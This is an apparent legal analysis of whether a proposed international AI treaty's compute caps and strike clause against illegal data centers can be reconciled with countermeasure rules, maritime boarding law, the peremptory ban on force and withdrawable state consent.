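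Countermeasures are meant to induce compliance, so they must be temporary and, as far as possible, reversible. A can argue that it meets this condition if it encrypts the model's weights and offers B the key once the run stops, but deleting the only copy looks like punishment.

Article 50(1)(a) excludes countermeasures that threaten or use force. A therefore cannot bomb the data center as a countermeasure, or threaten to, however serious B's breach is. Sabotage that physically destroys the chips is also barred if its scale makes it a use of force.

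States that are not injured have a weaker position, because Article 54 leaves open whether they may take countermeasures to protect a collective interest. The International Law Commission called the practice "sparse" but cited examples. In one, during the Kosovo crisis in 1998, Britain banned Yugoslav flights immediately instead of giving the year's notice its aviation agreement required. It argued that President Milošević had forfeited the right to that notice.

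Delerue, in *States' Discourse on Third-Party and Collective Countermeasures in Cyberspace* (2025), separates two ideas that governments often confuse. A *third-party* countermeasure responds to the breach of a duty owed to a group of states or to all states. A *collective* countermeasure helps an injured state that has asked for help, whatever duty the wrongdoer broke. Delerue found that only eleven of 33 states with published positions on cyber law discussed either kind. Six clearly supported some form, including Estonia, Ireland and Poland, while France and Canada said that current law does not permit collective countermeasures. Six supporters are too few to establish a customary right. An AI treaty's parties would do better to rely on Article 42 or to specify in the treaty who may respond to a breach. Article 55 of the Commission's text allows such special rules, though states cannot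 use them to escape a peremptory norm.

A cannot take countermeasures against State D for exceeding the training cap, because countermeasures are lawful only in response to a wrongful act, and D never joined the treaty and so is not bound by the cap. If A froze D's central bank reserves in violation of D's immunity, A would be the state in breach, and D could take countermeasures against A. Unless D has broken some other duty to A, A is limited to retorsion, such as refusing to sell D chips.

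### Boarding ships at sea

Treaties have regulated limited force most carefully on the high seas. A ship there is normally subject only to its flag state, the country where it is registered. Warships may board foreign vessels suspected of piracy, slave trading or having no nationality, but the law of the sea has no such exception for chip smuggling. *Authorizations for maritime law enforcement operations* (2017) lists flag-state consent and agreed pre-authorization among the usual legal bases for boarding, along with coastal-state jurisdiction, Security Council resolutions and the right of visit.

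By joining the *1995 Fish Stocks Agreement*, a flag state consents in advance to having its fishing vessels inspected by other parties. Under Article 21, a party may board and inspect these vessels in waters managed by a regional fisheries body it belongs to, even if the flag state is not a member of that body. If inspectors find clear evidence of a violation, they notify the flag state, which has three working days to investigate or let the inspecting state do so. If the violation is serious and the flag state does nothing, the inspectors may stay aboard and, where appropriate, have the ship brought to port.

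Under Article 22, inspectors must avoid force except where they need it for their own safety or someone obstructs their work. China still filed a declaration, reproduced by i-law, that an inspecting state may take enforcement action only in the manner and to the extent the flag state has authorized.

The *2005 Protocol to the Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Acts*, which deals with maritime terrorism and the transport of weapons of mass destruction, relies on case-by-case consent. Under Article 8*bis*, a state that suspects a ship asks the flag state for permission to board. The flag state may agree, search the ship itself, join the search or refuse. A flag state may also declare in advance that others can board if it hasn't answered within four hours. This rule applies only to flag states that choose it, though critics have attacked it as boarding without consent.

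Under Denmark's declaration, recorded in Verdragenbank's *Protocol of 2005 to the Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Acts*, permission to board means only that Denmark "will abstain from pleading infringement of Danish sovereignty". It therefore doesn't give the boarding state power to bring legal proceedings on Denmark's behalf.

The United States has also made bilateral boarding agreements with countries that register large numbers of foreign-owned ships. Under its 2004 agreement with Liberia, American officers may board a Liberian ship suspected of carrying weapons of mass destruction or related materials if Liberia doesn't reply within two hours of acknowledging a request to board. Liberia has still consented to the boarding, because it agreed in advance that its silence would count as permission.

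A drafter could adapt any of these models to ships carrying AI chips. The existing weapons agreements wouldn't normally cover this cargo, so the AI treaty would need its own boarding article. That article should keep force incidental to the search, as the existing treaties do, and make the boarding state liable for damage if it acts unlawfully. *The Prohibition of the Use of Force as Jus Cogens* (2014), among other works, explains why clauses of this kind do not breach the peremptory ban on force.

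Boarding a ship becomes military force when its purpose is no longer policing. In 2000, Surinamese patrol boats ordered an oil rig out of waters that Guyana also claimed, and warned that the consequences of staying would be the crew's responsibility. An arbitral tribunal accepted in 2007 that police at sea may use reasonable and necessary force, but found that this order was closer to a threat of military action. A navy's threat to sink a ship carrying AI chips unless it turned back would be open to the same objection.

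The flag also determines which ships the treaty covers. If State D refuses permission, A has no right under the AI treaty to stop a D-registered ship on the high seas, even if a company in a member state made every chip on board.

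## Testing the clause against the peremptory ban on force

If a measure is a use of force, the next question is whether states may agree to it by treaty at all. States can set aside most rules of international law among themselves. Two countries may agree, for example, to waive the immunity of each other's central bank reserves. But states can't agree to set aside a peremptory norm, and most lawyers think the ban on force is one.

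### What happens to a treaty that conflicts with a peremptory norm

Article 53 of the Vienna Convention voids a treaty that conflicts with an existing peremptory norm. If a new peremptory norm emerges later, Article 64 voids any conflicting treaty from that moment, but what the parties did under the treaty before then stays valid.

The two articles differ in how much of the treaty the parties can save. Under Article 53 the whole treaty is void, because Article 44(5) does not let the parties separate the offending clause from the rest. When the International Law Commission drafted this rule in the 1960s, some members thought it too harsh where only a small part of a treaty conflicted with a peremptory norm. The majority replied that the parties were free to revise the text.

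A treaty has a better chance of surviving a conflict under Article 64 than under Article 53. Under the International Law Commission's 2022 conclusions, the parties can keep the rest of the treaty if they can apply it without the offending clause, if that clause was not an essential basis of their consent, and if continuing would not be unjust. It would be hard to show that the strike clause in MIRI's draft was inessential, because MIRI treats deterrence as central to the plan. But Article 64 would matter only if the peremptory norm on force expanded after states had signed. The existing norm is decades old, so an adviser should assume that Article 53 applies.

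The 2022 conclusions follow the Convention closely. Conclusion 10 restates Articles 53 and 64, and conclusion 11 adds that a treaty that conflicts with a peremptory norm from the start is "void in whole". Under conclusion 12, the parties must undo, as far as possible, the results of anything they did in reliance on the offending clause, but not what they did under the other clauses. For example, if State A had bombed a data center in State B under a void AI treaty, A would have to make good the damage as far as it could, but no party would have to destroy the records of earlier inspections. The conclusions are not binding, and in December 2022 the General Assembly postponed its discussion of them.

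The United States signed the Vienna Convention but never ratified it. That makes little difference here, because Article 53's definition of a peremptory norm is now widely accepted as customary law (Johnston 2021). American officials have also relied on the rule. In December 1979, as Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, the State Department's legal adviser, Roberts Owen, considered whether a Soviet-Afghan treaty could justify the intervention. He wrote that if the treaty did support it, the treaty would be void because it conflicted with the peremptory norm in Article 2(4) of the UN Charter.

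Such statements are rare. The Commission explains that states have seldom invoked Article 53 because they seldom make treaties that conflict with peremptory norms. A 1993 judgment of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights gives some idea of how one clause can void a whole treaty. The side seeking reparation for victims from the Saramaka, a community in Suriname descended from people who had escaped slavery, relied on an old agreement between the community and the Netherlands. The Saramaka had also promised in that agreement to capture and return other escaped slaves. The court held that even if the agreement was a treaty, that promise made it void.

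### How much of the ban is peremptory

Scholars who accept that there is a peremptory norm on force disagree about what it covers. Some include the whole of Article 2(4). Oscar Schachter, for example, called it "the exemplary case of a peremptory norm". In its 1966 commentary on the draft Vienna Convention, the Commission described the Charter's law on the prohibition of force as a "conspicuous example" of such a norm. As an example of a void treaty, it gave one that contemplates an unlawful use of force contrary to the Charter's principles. A strike clause could easily fit that description, but the word "unlawful" leaves open which uses of force the Commission meant.

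The International Court of Justice quoted the "conspicuous example" sentence in *Nicaragua*, and lawyers still disagree about why. Green, in *Questioning the Peremptory Status of the Prohibition of the Use of Force*, thinks the court was agreeing that the ban is peremptory. Others, including Dinah Shelton, think the court cited the sentence only as evidence that the ban is customary law. The court also noted that both Nicaragua and the United States had treated the ban as peremptory in their written arguments, so an American government defending an AI strike clause would have to explain why the US position had changed.

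Article 2(4) bans threats of force as well as force itself, and Green doubts that the ban on threats can be peremptory. Governments often threaten one another without anyone objecting on legal grounds. If Green is right, a treaty that merely threatened to bomb violators would not be void for that reason. But Article XII of MIRI's draft also lets the parties carry out the threat.

On the narrowest reading, only the ban on aggression is peremptory. The best evidence for this is the annex to the 2022 conclusions, which lists "the prohibition of aggression" but not lesser uses of force. But the Commission compiled that list from its earlier work and kept the earlier wording. It said it had not applied its own test for peremptory norms to the list or tried to define the scope of any norm on it. Government statements also point to a wider norm. Olivier Corten gives evidence, which Johnston finds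 convincing, that states have described the ban on force in general, not only the ban on aggression, as peremptory.

The narrow reading would be of limited benefit to an AI coalition. The General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression includes bombing another state's territory, although the Security Council may decide that an incident was too minor to count. A missile strike that destroyed a data center would probably be aggression. Malware that destroyed a few racks of chips might be a use of force without being aggression. On the narrow reading, a treaty that allowed only sabotage on that scale would not be void, but the sabotage would still need a legal basis under the Charter.

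Anyone who thinks the whole ban is peremptory has to explain its exceptions. States may not derogate from a peremptory norm, yet they may use force in self-defense or with the Security Council's authorization. Nobody believes that the North Atlantic Treaty is void, but Green points out that it would be if the ban were peremptory without its exceptions, because the treaty's members promise to help one another after an armed attack, with armed force if necessary.

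One solution is to write the exceptions into the norm, but Green shows that this is hard. Suppose the norm bans force except when a state acts under Article 51 or with the Council's authorization. That wording leaves out necessity and proportionality, which come from customary law. It also includes Article 51's duty to report to the Council, although a state can fail to report and still have acted lawfully. Once Green adds the missing conditions, the wording becomes too long to be of much use.

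States also disagree about some of the conditions, especially whether a state may strike before an attack. After Israel bombed Iraq's unfinished Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981, twenty-five states sent letters of condemnation to the president of the Security Council. Yet Israel, Pakistan and Britain have argued at times that a state may act against an imminent attack. Green doubts that the international community "as a whole" can have accepted a norm with such disputed limits. Green also worries that making the exceptions peremptory would freeze the law of self-defense, because only a new peremptory norm can change an old one. Green concludes that lawyers have accepted the ban's peremptory status too uncritically, not that the ban lacks that status.

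Johnston avoids most of these difficulties by starting with the customary ban and removing every kind of force that states generally accept as lawful. Johnston argues that the peremptory norm bans the force that remains, which lacks the host state's consent, has no valid authorization under the Charter, and is not lawful self-defense. The norm need not spell out the conditions of self-defense, because it refers to whatever the law of self-defense requires at the time. Governments can therefore keep arguing about imminence without changing the norm.

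Johnston supports this with the Security Council's voting practice. The Charter's text appears to require every permanent member to vote for a resolution that authorizes force, but states came to accept that an abstention does not block one. They made that change through ordinary practice, without the very large majority of states that a new peremptory norm would have needed.

This flexibility has a limit that matters for Article XII. Johnston suggests that expanding self-defense into a broader right of self-help or self-preservation would change the peremptory norm itself. Bombing a company's data center because its next model might escape human control looks much more like self-preservation than a response to an armed attack. If so, the members of an AI treaty could not create the right just by agreeing among themselves. A very large majority of the world's states would have to accept it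 as part of a new peremptory norm.

### Derogations, exceptions and the scope of a rule

Sondre Torp Helmersen's article *The Prohibition of the Use of Force as Jus Cogens* distinguishes three ideas that lawyers often conflate when they say force is sometimes allowed.

- A *derogation* sets a rule aside for certain states. If A and B agree that either may bomb D whenever D trains a large model, they are trying to derogate from the ban on force.
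- An *exception* is a general rule that permits what another rule would otherwise forbid. Helmersen classifies self-defense this way, since every state has the right under customary law.
- The *scope* of a rule is the conduct it covers in the first place. Helmersen places force used with the host state's consent outside the scope of the ban. When a government invites a neighbor's troops to help fight a rebellion, there is no ban to set aside.

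A treaty clause authorizing force conflicts with the peremptory ban only if it derogates from the ban. The Security Council's power to authorize force is hard to classify because it comes from a treaty, and Helmersen examines eight possible explanations for it. One is that force under a treaty falls outside the ban. That explanation would help an AI coalition, but it would also let any two states authorize a war against a third by signing an agreement. Helmersen treats other treaties that permit force as a separate group whose validity lawyers dispute.

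Johnston (2018), in *Derogation and the scope of the jus cogens norm*, describes two competing views of what counts as derogation. On the narrow view, states derogate from a rule only when they contract out of it among themselves. On the broad view, which Johnston favors, any rule that would make the forbidden conduct lawful is a derogation. A treaty clause that permits the bombing of D is a derogation on both views.

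On the broad view, a coalition that bombed D also could not plead *necessity* if its treaty turned out to be void, though it would be likely to try. A state may sometimes plead necessity when it had no other way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and supporters of Article XII describe superintelligence in much the same terms. But under Article 26 of the Articles on State Responsibility, which conclusion 18 of the 2022 text repeats, necessity cannot excuse the breach of a peremptory norm. In 2015 an arbitral tribunal relied on Article 26 when it refused to let Zimbabwe plead necessity for racial discrimination.

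According to Johnston, an attempt to derogate from a peremptory norm has no legal effect, but states don't incur responsibility merely by trying. A would therefore break the ban only when it bombed D, not when it signed the clause with B.

### Why a government may invite foreign troops

A single government can make foreign force lawful by asking for it, which seems odd if states cannot set the ban aside by treaty. Governments regularly make such requests, as Mali did in January 2013 when it asked France to send troops against advancing armed groups. Lawyers explain the effect of these requests in two ways.

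One explanation makes the lack of consent part of the definition of unlawful force, as it is part of the definition of theft. Someone who borrows a car with the owner's permission needs no excuse, because no theft occurred.

The other explanation treats all force on foreign territory as unlawful by default and consent as an excuse. Under Article 20 of the Articles on State Responsibility, an act is not wrongful toward a state that validly consents to it, as long as the act stays within the limits of the consent. But Article 26 makes this and the other excuses in the same chapter unavailable for breaches of peremptory norms. If the entire ban were peremptory and consent were only an excuse, France's operation in Mali would have been unlawful despite the invitation. The Commission did not intend that result, since its 2001 commentary on Article 26 accepts that a state may validly consent to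 a foreign military presence for a lawful purpose.

Johnston shows that lawyers can settle the peremptory question without choosing between the two explanations of consent. If consent is part of the ban's definition, invited force never breaches the ban. If consent is an excuse, invited force breaches the ordinary customary ban, but Article 20 excuses the breach. Even then, the peremptory part of the ban does not cover invited force, because states accept that consent can make force lawful. Article 26 therefore does not prevent a state from relying on consent.

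The choice still matters to treaty drafters. Suppose B joins an AI treaty and agrees that other parties may disable illegal data centers on its territory. A then destroys one, and B complains. If consent is part of the definition, B would probably have to show that it had not consented to this operation. If consent is an excuse, A would have to prove that B consented and that the strike met the treaty's conditions, for example that the building was being used for a prohibited training run. Article 27 also leaves open whether a state with a valid excuse must still compensate the other for material loss. Drafters can avoid both disputes by stating in the treaty who must prove what and who must pay for any loss.

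Under either explanation, A has permission only for what B agreed to. The 1974 definition of aggression includes using troops who are in another country by agreement "in contravention of the conditions provided for in the agreement". If B let A's soldiers in to disable one data center and they went on to seize a chip factory, A could be committing aggression even though B had invited its soldiers in.

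B may also try to revoke its consent before the strike, though it may not be able to revoke consent given by treaty. If B validly revokes its consent and the clause still lets A strike, the clause authorizes force without consent and is an attempted derogation. MIRI's draft still allows strikes on a state that has withdrawn, so it has this problem if withdrawal ends the state's consent.

### Applying each reading to a clause that covers everyone

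Article XII covers parties and non-parties in the same sentence. Suppose A relies on it to bomb one data center in B, a party that still consents, and another in D, a non-party that does not consent. Neither B nor D has attacked anyone or is about to, and the Security Council has not authorized force. The table assumes that a court reads the clause literally.

| What is peremptory | Strike in B | Strike in D | The treaty |
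|---|---|---|---|
| All of Article 2(4) | Lawful if consent is part of the definition | Unlawful | Void |
| Only the ban on aggression | Lawful | Unlawful, and probably aggression | Probably void |
| The ban on force without consent, Charter authorization or self-defense | Lawful | Unlawful | Void |
| None of the ban, if Green's doubts prove correct | Lawful | Unlawful | Not void on this ground |

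The strike in D is unlawful on every reading, because the Charter and customary law protect D whether or not the ban is peremptory. The strike in B is lawful on every reading except one that makes the whole ban peremptory and treats consent as an excuse. Governments reject that reading in practice. The debate over the scope of the peremptory ban matters mainly for whether the compute caps survive. Even if the caps survive, Article 103 gives the parties' Charter duties priority over the strike clause.

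Extending the clause to non-parties puts the rest of the treaty at risk. If the clause covered only force that the host state consents to, it would not conflict with the peremptory ban on force. Once it also covers force against non-parties, Article 44(5) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties prevents the parties from deleting that part and keeping the rest.

The North Atlantic Treaty provides for force only after an armed attack on a member, which keeps it within self-defense. But in 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia, which had not attacked any member. Green quotes Michael Glennon, a critic of the concept of peremptory norms, who observed that, under the doctrine, any treaty providing a basis for that campaign would have been void from the start. Article XII would provide such a basis for bombing D.

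A court might still save the treaty by interpreting the clause narrowly. Under the Commission's conclusion 20, where a treaty may conflict with a peremptory norm, interpreters should read it consistently with the norm "as far as possible". In 2016, the European Union's Court of Justice took a similar approach to a trade agreement between the EU and Morocco. It held that the agreement did not apply to Western Sahara, because applying it there would have disregarded the territory's right to self-determination.

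Lawyers defending Article XII would begin with its first paragraph, which cites Article 51 of the Charter. They could argue that the parties meant to authorize force against non-parties only where self-defense already allows it. On this narrow reading, the treaty would be valid but would give A no new right to bomb D. The Commission warns that interpreters may not go beyond the ordinary rules of interpretation, and the narrow reading is hard to reconcile with the text, which also lets a party act before prohibited AI work has begun. A judge who wanted to save the compute caps might accept the narrow reading anyway, but a drafter shouldn't count on that.

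The Commission also distinguishes between what a rule means and how a state applies it. Suppose the clause allowed force against non-parties only "to the extent permitted by the Charter of the United Nations". If A misjudged the law and bombed D, A would be responsible for an unlawful strike, but the treaty would remain valid.

The parties' promise in paragraph 8 not to treat a strike as aggression may also conflict with conclusion 19, under which no state may recognize as lawful a situation created by a serious breach of a peremptory norm, or help to maintain it. A breach is serious if it is gross or systematic. If A invaded D and occupied a chip factory for a year, B and C could not accept the occupation as lawful, whatever they had promised A. A decision by the treaty's Executive Council would not change this, because under conclusion 16 an international organization's decisions are not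 binding so far as they conflict with a peremptory norm.

Finally, a party, B, that regretted joining could argue that the strike clause makes the whole treaty void. If the treaty was void from the start, B could leave without giving twelve months' notice and without handing over or disabling its large chip clusters. Conclusion 21 is meant to stop states from declaring a treaty void and leaving at once. It recommends that B notify the other parties in writing and normally wait at least three months for objections. If a party objects, the states concerned should seek a peaceful settlement. If they have not reached one within twelve months and the objecting state offers to take the dispute to the International Court of Justice, B should keep to the treaty until the court has ruled.

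The Vienna Convention makes a similar procedure binding on its parties and lets either side take a dispute about peremptory norms to the court. But the United States is not a party, and China joined with a reservation to the article that gives the court this power. If the two countries disagreed about whether the strike clause voided the compute caps, neither could use that article to force the other into court.

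## Consent given in advance by treaty, and whether it can be withdrawn

A host government's consent at the time of a foreign strike removes most of the legal difficulty. A treaty clause authorizing strikes relies instead on consent given earlier, by ministers who may have left office long before the clause is used. Suppose State B joins an AI treaty that lets other parties disable illegal data centers on its territory. Four years later, B's voters elect a government that wants a national AI champion, and a company there starts a training run above the treaty's cap. State A announces that it will destroy the data center under the treaty, and B's new president tells A to stay out.

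Lawyers disagree about whether B's signature counted as consent to force. Those who think it did disagree about whether the president's refusal cancels that consent.

### A treaty as consent given early

The case for treaty clauses that consent to force in advance extends the usual argument about invitations, which is that force is not used "against" a state if its legitimate government has agreed to it. Peter Harrell relied on that argument in 2008. Hathaway and colleagues, drawing on Harrell and on a similar view of Ian Brownlie's, add that the argument still holds if the government consents years ahead. On this view, force within the treaty's terms falls outside the ban on the use of force, so the parties have not set any rule aside.

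A 1903 treaty gave the United States advance consent to intervene in Cuba to protect "life, property and liberty", and Theodore Roosevelt invoked it to justify intervening there in 1906. By the mid-twentieth century, states had mostly stopped making such agreements, mainly because critics saw them as tools of colonial coercion. Hathaway and colleagues want to revive them within regional organizations to stop atrocities. They argue that a state which joins uses its sovereignty to guard against its own later failure, as Ulysses tied himself to the mast so that he could not steer toward the Sirens.

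A government might want to bind its successors in the same way over AI, since other states will accept a compute cap more readily if B can't easily abandon it. But the comparison with Ulysses is much less persuasive here. Hathaway and colleagues had in mind a state whose institutions can no longer protect its people, while B's institutions work and its voters have changed their minds about a policy, as elections are meant to allow.

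### The objection that no treaty can do this

Louis Henkin thought a treaty right to invade Panama would be void, and Michael Reisman denied that a 1921 treaty entitled the Soviet Union to enter Iran. Both reasoned that the rules protecting a state from intervention are peremptory.

Lawyers who agree that the peremptory ban does not cover force used with the host state's consent can still disagree about whether A may strike B, because they may disagree about when B must have consented. If B's signature counts as consent for as long as the treaty lasts, A has B's consent and the ban does not apply. If only B's present wishes count, A is acting without consent, and a clause that authorizes the strike anyway is an attempt to contract out of a peremptory rule.

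Butchard recounts in *Territorial Integrity, Political Independence, and Consent* that James Crawford, who guided the Articles on State Responsibility through the International Law Commission, suggested distinguishing consent that *applies* Article 2(4), which may be valid, from consent that *displaces* it, which is invalid if the rule is peremptory. Permission to disable an undeclared chip cluster after the host has refused an inspection seems to apply the rule, while permission to use whatever force a neighbor thinks necessary, for as long as the neighbor likes, seems to displace it. Butchard objects that Crawford never says where the threshold lies, so a drafter can't tell how many conditions would be enough.

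Critics also invoke self-determination, the right of a people to choose its own political future. Lieblich's *Intervention and Consent* (2011) quotes Brad Roth's version of this objection, that "past consent is no consent". The objection is strong against a clause that lets foreigners decide who governs B, but weaker against a clause about chips, because B's people can still choose their government after a strike, though they have lost some control over their AI policy.

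Almost nobody has tested the claim of invalidity in practice. Opinio Juris' *Consent to the Use of Force, Jus Cogens, and Manifest Violations*, a 2013 legal commentary, reports no known instance in which a state's consent to an agreement failed because the agreement's subject matter breached a peremptory norm. The Saramaka ruling comes close, but the court did not decide whether the old agreement was a treaty. An adviser who tells a government that its strike clause is void therefore relies mostly on principle and scholarship.

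### Who may refuse on the state's behalf

A state can consent or object only through people, and sometimes several people claim to speak for it. David Wippman's 1995 article *Treaty-Based Intervention: Who Can Say No?* addresses this problem. If the government in office when the intervention occurs represents the state as a whole, its decision may count as the state's. Where the political community is clearly split, as in Cyprus, Wippman would divide the authority to make or revoke an intervention treaty between the communities.

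A year later, Wippman's *Military Intervention, Regional Organizations, and Host-State Consent* explained why lawyers normally treat whoever controls a country as speaking for it. Other states can't ignore an effective government, however it came to power. Outsiders can also check who has control, and control is rough evidence of a connection between the government and the people. This presumption weakens when an armed opposition seriously challenges the government's control.

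Wippman tested the idea of advance consent on a hypothetical by Tom Farer, in which some Caribbean democracies and interested NATO members make a treaty to protect elected governments. After a coup, the treaty lets the other members intervene if the ousted officials ask, or by a two-thirds vote if nobody can reach those officials. Farer thought such an intervention lawful because the target state had agreed to it. Wippman was more cautious, but thought that usurpers who had not yet consolidated their control should not be able to revoke the state's consent by themselves.

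The Organization of American States took a similar position in 2009, when the leaders of a coup in Honduras tried to withdraw the country before the organization could suspend it. Its assistant secretary-general replied that only legitimate governments could withdraw. So if officers in B seized the capital and a government AI laboratory, and the ousted president asked A to destroy the laboratory's chips, A could plausibly disregard the officers' objection.

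A state relying on advance treaty consent to intervene would still do well to get the request in writing. In 1997 Sierra Leone and Nigeria had an agreement under which Nigeria could use force to help Sierra Leone against internal or external threats. Soldiers overthrew President Ahmed Kabbah that May, and the next day he asked Nigeria to intervene. Lieblich considers this a fairly easy case because Nigeria had ad hoc consent from the recognized president as well as the treaty.

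When two people claim a state's presidency, it is harder to know whose consent counts. In 2019 the United States and many other countries recognized Juan Guaidó as interim president of Venezuela, while the army continued to support Nicolás Maduro. Kritsiotis, Corten and Fox (2023), in *Intervention and the Problematisation of Consent*, use the episode to show how hard it can be to decide who speaks for a state. They also warn that a state that recognizes a new government too early may be accused of unlawful intervention. A coalition enforcing an AI treaty would be tempted to recognize whichever claimant agreed to a strike.

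None of this helps A in the opening example. B's president won an election and controls the country, so on Wippman's analysis the president's refusal counts as B's.

### When a functioning government objects

According to Lieblich, Yoram Dinstein holds that a state can always withdraw its consent to intervention, even if doing so breaks a treaty, as long as it still has a government able to act. Lieblich agrees, reasoning that once the state withdraws consent, force on its territory violates Article 2(4), and that a treaty can't excuse the violation because that rule is peremptory. On this reasoning, the right to withdraw consent also prevails over any notice period or other formality in the treaty.

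The argument's first step holds only if B's consent ends when B says so, which Hathaway and colleagues deny. In a chapter published in 2000, Wippman had already reached the argument's conclusion without relying entirely on peremptory status. Wippman would read an implied right of revocation into agreements to allow armed intervention, because they affect the core of a state's independence and may endanger international peace. If a state's past and present will conflict, "the will of the State at the moment of intervention should prevail".

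The Institut de droit international, a respected private association of international lawyers, adopted the resolution *Military assistance on request* in 2011. It requires a separate request for each operation, even when a treaty already provides for military assistance. It also allows the host state to withdraw its consent at any time, whatever it agreed by treaty.

The resolution is not binding, and it covers only cases where foreign troops help a government against people on its territory during riots, terrorism and other violence below the level of civil war. Bombing a company that B's government supports would not help that government, so lawyers for A could argue that the resolution doesn't apply. Lawyers for B would answer that if foreign troops need fresh consent to help a government, a state needs it at least as much to bomb another's territory.

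Hathaway and colleagues reply that an absolute right to revoke would make these treaties useless. A state that accepts a treaty also accepts its rules on exit, and agreeing to be bound is itself an exercise of sovereignty. They find some support in the International Court of Justice's judgment in *Democratic Republic of the Congo v. Uganda* (2005).

Laurent Kabila took power in Congo in May 1997 with armed support from Rwanda and Uganda, and let Ugandan troops operate in the east. In April 1998, Congo and Uganda signed a protocol on security along their border. At the end of July, Kabila announced that the presence of all foreign forces in Congo was over, but the Ugandans stayed. Uganda told the court that the announcement applied only to Rwandan troops. The court held that Congo could withdraw its consent without particular formalities, and had done so by August 8 at the latest, when it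 openly accused Uganda of invading.

The court also found that Congo's consent predated the protocol and could "thus" be withdrawn at any time. Hathaway and colleagues infer that withdrawing consent given by treaty would have been subject to the treaty's formalities. Lieblich reads the same judgment as consistent with a right to withdraw without formalities in every case. The word "thus" suggests that the judges connected Congo's freedom to withdraw with the informal origin of its consent. But they had no treaty-based consent before them and did not say how they would have treated it, so neither side can cite the judgment as a ruling on strike clauses.

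The judgment does settle that if A relies on B's informal permission, B can end it with a public statement. A takes a serious risk if it relies on ambiguities in the wording of that statement.

The General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression slightly supports the permissive side. Article 3(e) includes troops who are in a country by agreement and stay "beyond the termination of the agreement". Hathaway and colleagues could point out that this refers to the end of the agreement, not to the host withdrawing consent while the agreement is in force. Lieblich nevertheless treats foreign forces that remain after such a withdrawal as committing aggression.

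Article 3(e) applies only to forces already inside the host country. It would cover a unit that A had stationed beside a chip cluster in B, but a missile fired from A would come under the definition's separate item on bombardment. *Use of Force: Military Assistance on Request* (International Law Association, 2022) includes in its study of force troops who stay longer than the host country allows, even if they never fire a shot. So if B ordered the unit to leave and it stayed peacefully at its post, A could still face a claim that it was using force.

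Much of this debate fails to separate whether B breaches the treaty by refusing the strike from whether A may carry it out anyway. B may break its promise to the other parties by refusing, but it doesn't follow that A may use force. Similarly, a patient who booked an operation months ago can still refuse it on the day. The hospital may be entitled to charge for the lost appointment, but the surgeon may not operate. B could likewise owe reparation for breaking the treaty and face sanctions or countermeasures while keeping its protection against force. This fits Dinstein's position and leaves the treaty with some effect, though less than its supporters want.

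Writing about peacekeepers, Wippman proposes as a compromise that a state should be free to revoke its consent but should give reasonable notice, so that everyone can prepare. The problem arose in 1967, when Egypt told UN troops to leave its territory a few weeks before the Six-Day War. Ten years earlier, Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld had recorded an understanding that the force could stay until Egypt and the UN agreed that its task was complete, but his successor, U Thant, concluded that the UN had no legal choice but to go. Notice would make sense for foreign inspectors and guards at B's data centers, who need time to leave. That reason doesn't apply to an air strike that A hasn't yet launched, because A's bombers are not in B.

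An adviser to A should assume that the president's objection is effective. Dinstein, Lieblich and Wippman support that view, as does the Institut de droit international within the limits of its resolution. The contrary view has serious defenders, but no judgment has adopted it. The International Law Association's committee says that nobody contests consent as a basis for force, yet it repeats an earlier committee's warning that the implications of withdrawing consent "raise important questions". A government that ordered an air strike in reliance on the contrary view would be acting on an unsettled point of law.

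### Testing the comparison with the UN Charter

Hathaway and colleagues also defend holding B to its promise by comparing that promise to UN membership. A state that joins the United Nations accepts that the Security Council may authorize force on its territory under Chapter VII of the Charter, and it can't stop such an operation by renouncing the Charter the night before. If that advance commitment survives a later objection, they argue, so can a commitment in another treaty.

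The comparison with Chapter VII of the UN Charter disproves the claim that a state can never bind itself in advance to accept force. Taken literally, "past consent is no consent" would invalidate Chapter VII. But the comparison doesn't show that any group of states can create a similar power.

Force authorized by the Council is lawful whether or not the target agrees at the time, because the ban on force allows for it. Butchard traces this to the drafting of the Charter in San Francisco in 1945. When Norway's delegate worried about the wording of Article 2(4), the British delegate replied that no force was contemplated beyond UN action and self-defense. The reply left out treaty rights to intervene, but it also left out invitations from a host government, so the exchange doesn't rule out force by consent. It does show that the drafters provided for Council action in the rule itself. By contrast,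 the only legal basis for A's strike is B's consent, and whether that consent still stands is in dispute.

Most ordinary treaties, including MIRI's draft, also let members withdraw, whereas the UN Charter has no withdrawal clause. Most lawyers think a state can't leave the UN at will. Indonesia announced in January 1965 that it was withdrawing, but when it returned the following year, the UN treated its absence as a pause in cooperation and did not make it reapply.

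The Security Council can authorize force only with nine of fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member, whereas A can decide alone under Article XII of MIRI's draft. Hathaway and colleagues concede that a regional treaty is not equivalent to the UN Charter, and Article XII differs from the Charter more than the regional treaties they have in mind do.

### Leaving the treaty

B's president might try to escape the strike clause by leaving the treaty altogether. Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention, a state may withdraw as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties agree. MIRI's draft requires twelve months' notice, so B would remain a party for a year even if the president announced that it was leaving immediately. In Hathaway and colleagues' view, B's advance consent would also last for that year.

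Under Article 56, a party to a treaty that doesn't mention withdrawal has no right to leave unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right, and even then it must give at least twelve months' notice. Omitting an exit clause would therefore make it harder for members to leave, but it would also strengthen the argument that the treaty displaces the ban on force, because the members' consent might never end.

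The president could also plead a fundamental change of circumstances under Article 62. B would have to show that the parties had not foreseen the change, that the earlier circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and that the change radically transformed the obligations B still had to perform. The rapid progress of AI would be a weak basis for this plea because the parties to MIRI's draft plainly expect it, since they let the Director-General change the training limits at once in an emergency. B would have a better case if a major non-party trained models far above the cap, leaving the members bound by limits that no longer kept anyone safe. But courts rarely accept this plea. In the 1997 dam case, the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's argument, which relied on the fall of communism, the project's declining value and new environmental knowledge. A state also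 can't rely on a change that results from its own breach, such as its decision to tolerate an illegal training run.

Even if B succeeded under Article 62, it would not be released immediately, because the Convention's notice procedure applies here too. Hathaway and colleagues point out that special urgency can shorten the usual three-month wait but doesn't remove the duty to notify.

B's lawyers might argue instead that the original signature was defective, for example because the previous government never obtained parliament's approval. Article 46 allows this argument only if the violation was manifest and concerned a fundamental rule about who may conclude treaties. According to Opinio Juris, courts have tended to dismiss such claims, and Article 42 presents the Convention's list of grounds for invalidity as exclusive, which makes it hard to invent a new one for treaties about force.

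None of these routes lets B leave the treaty before A's bombers arrive. The president's best argument is still that B has withdrawn its consent to the strike, whether or not it remains a party to the treaty.

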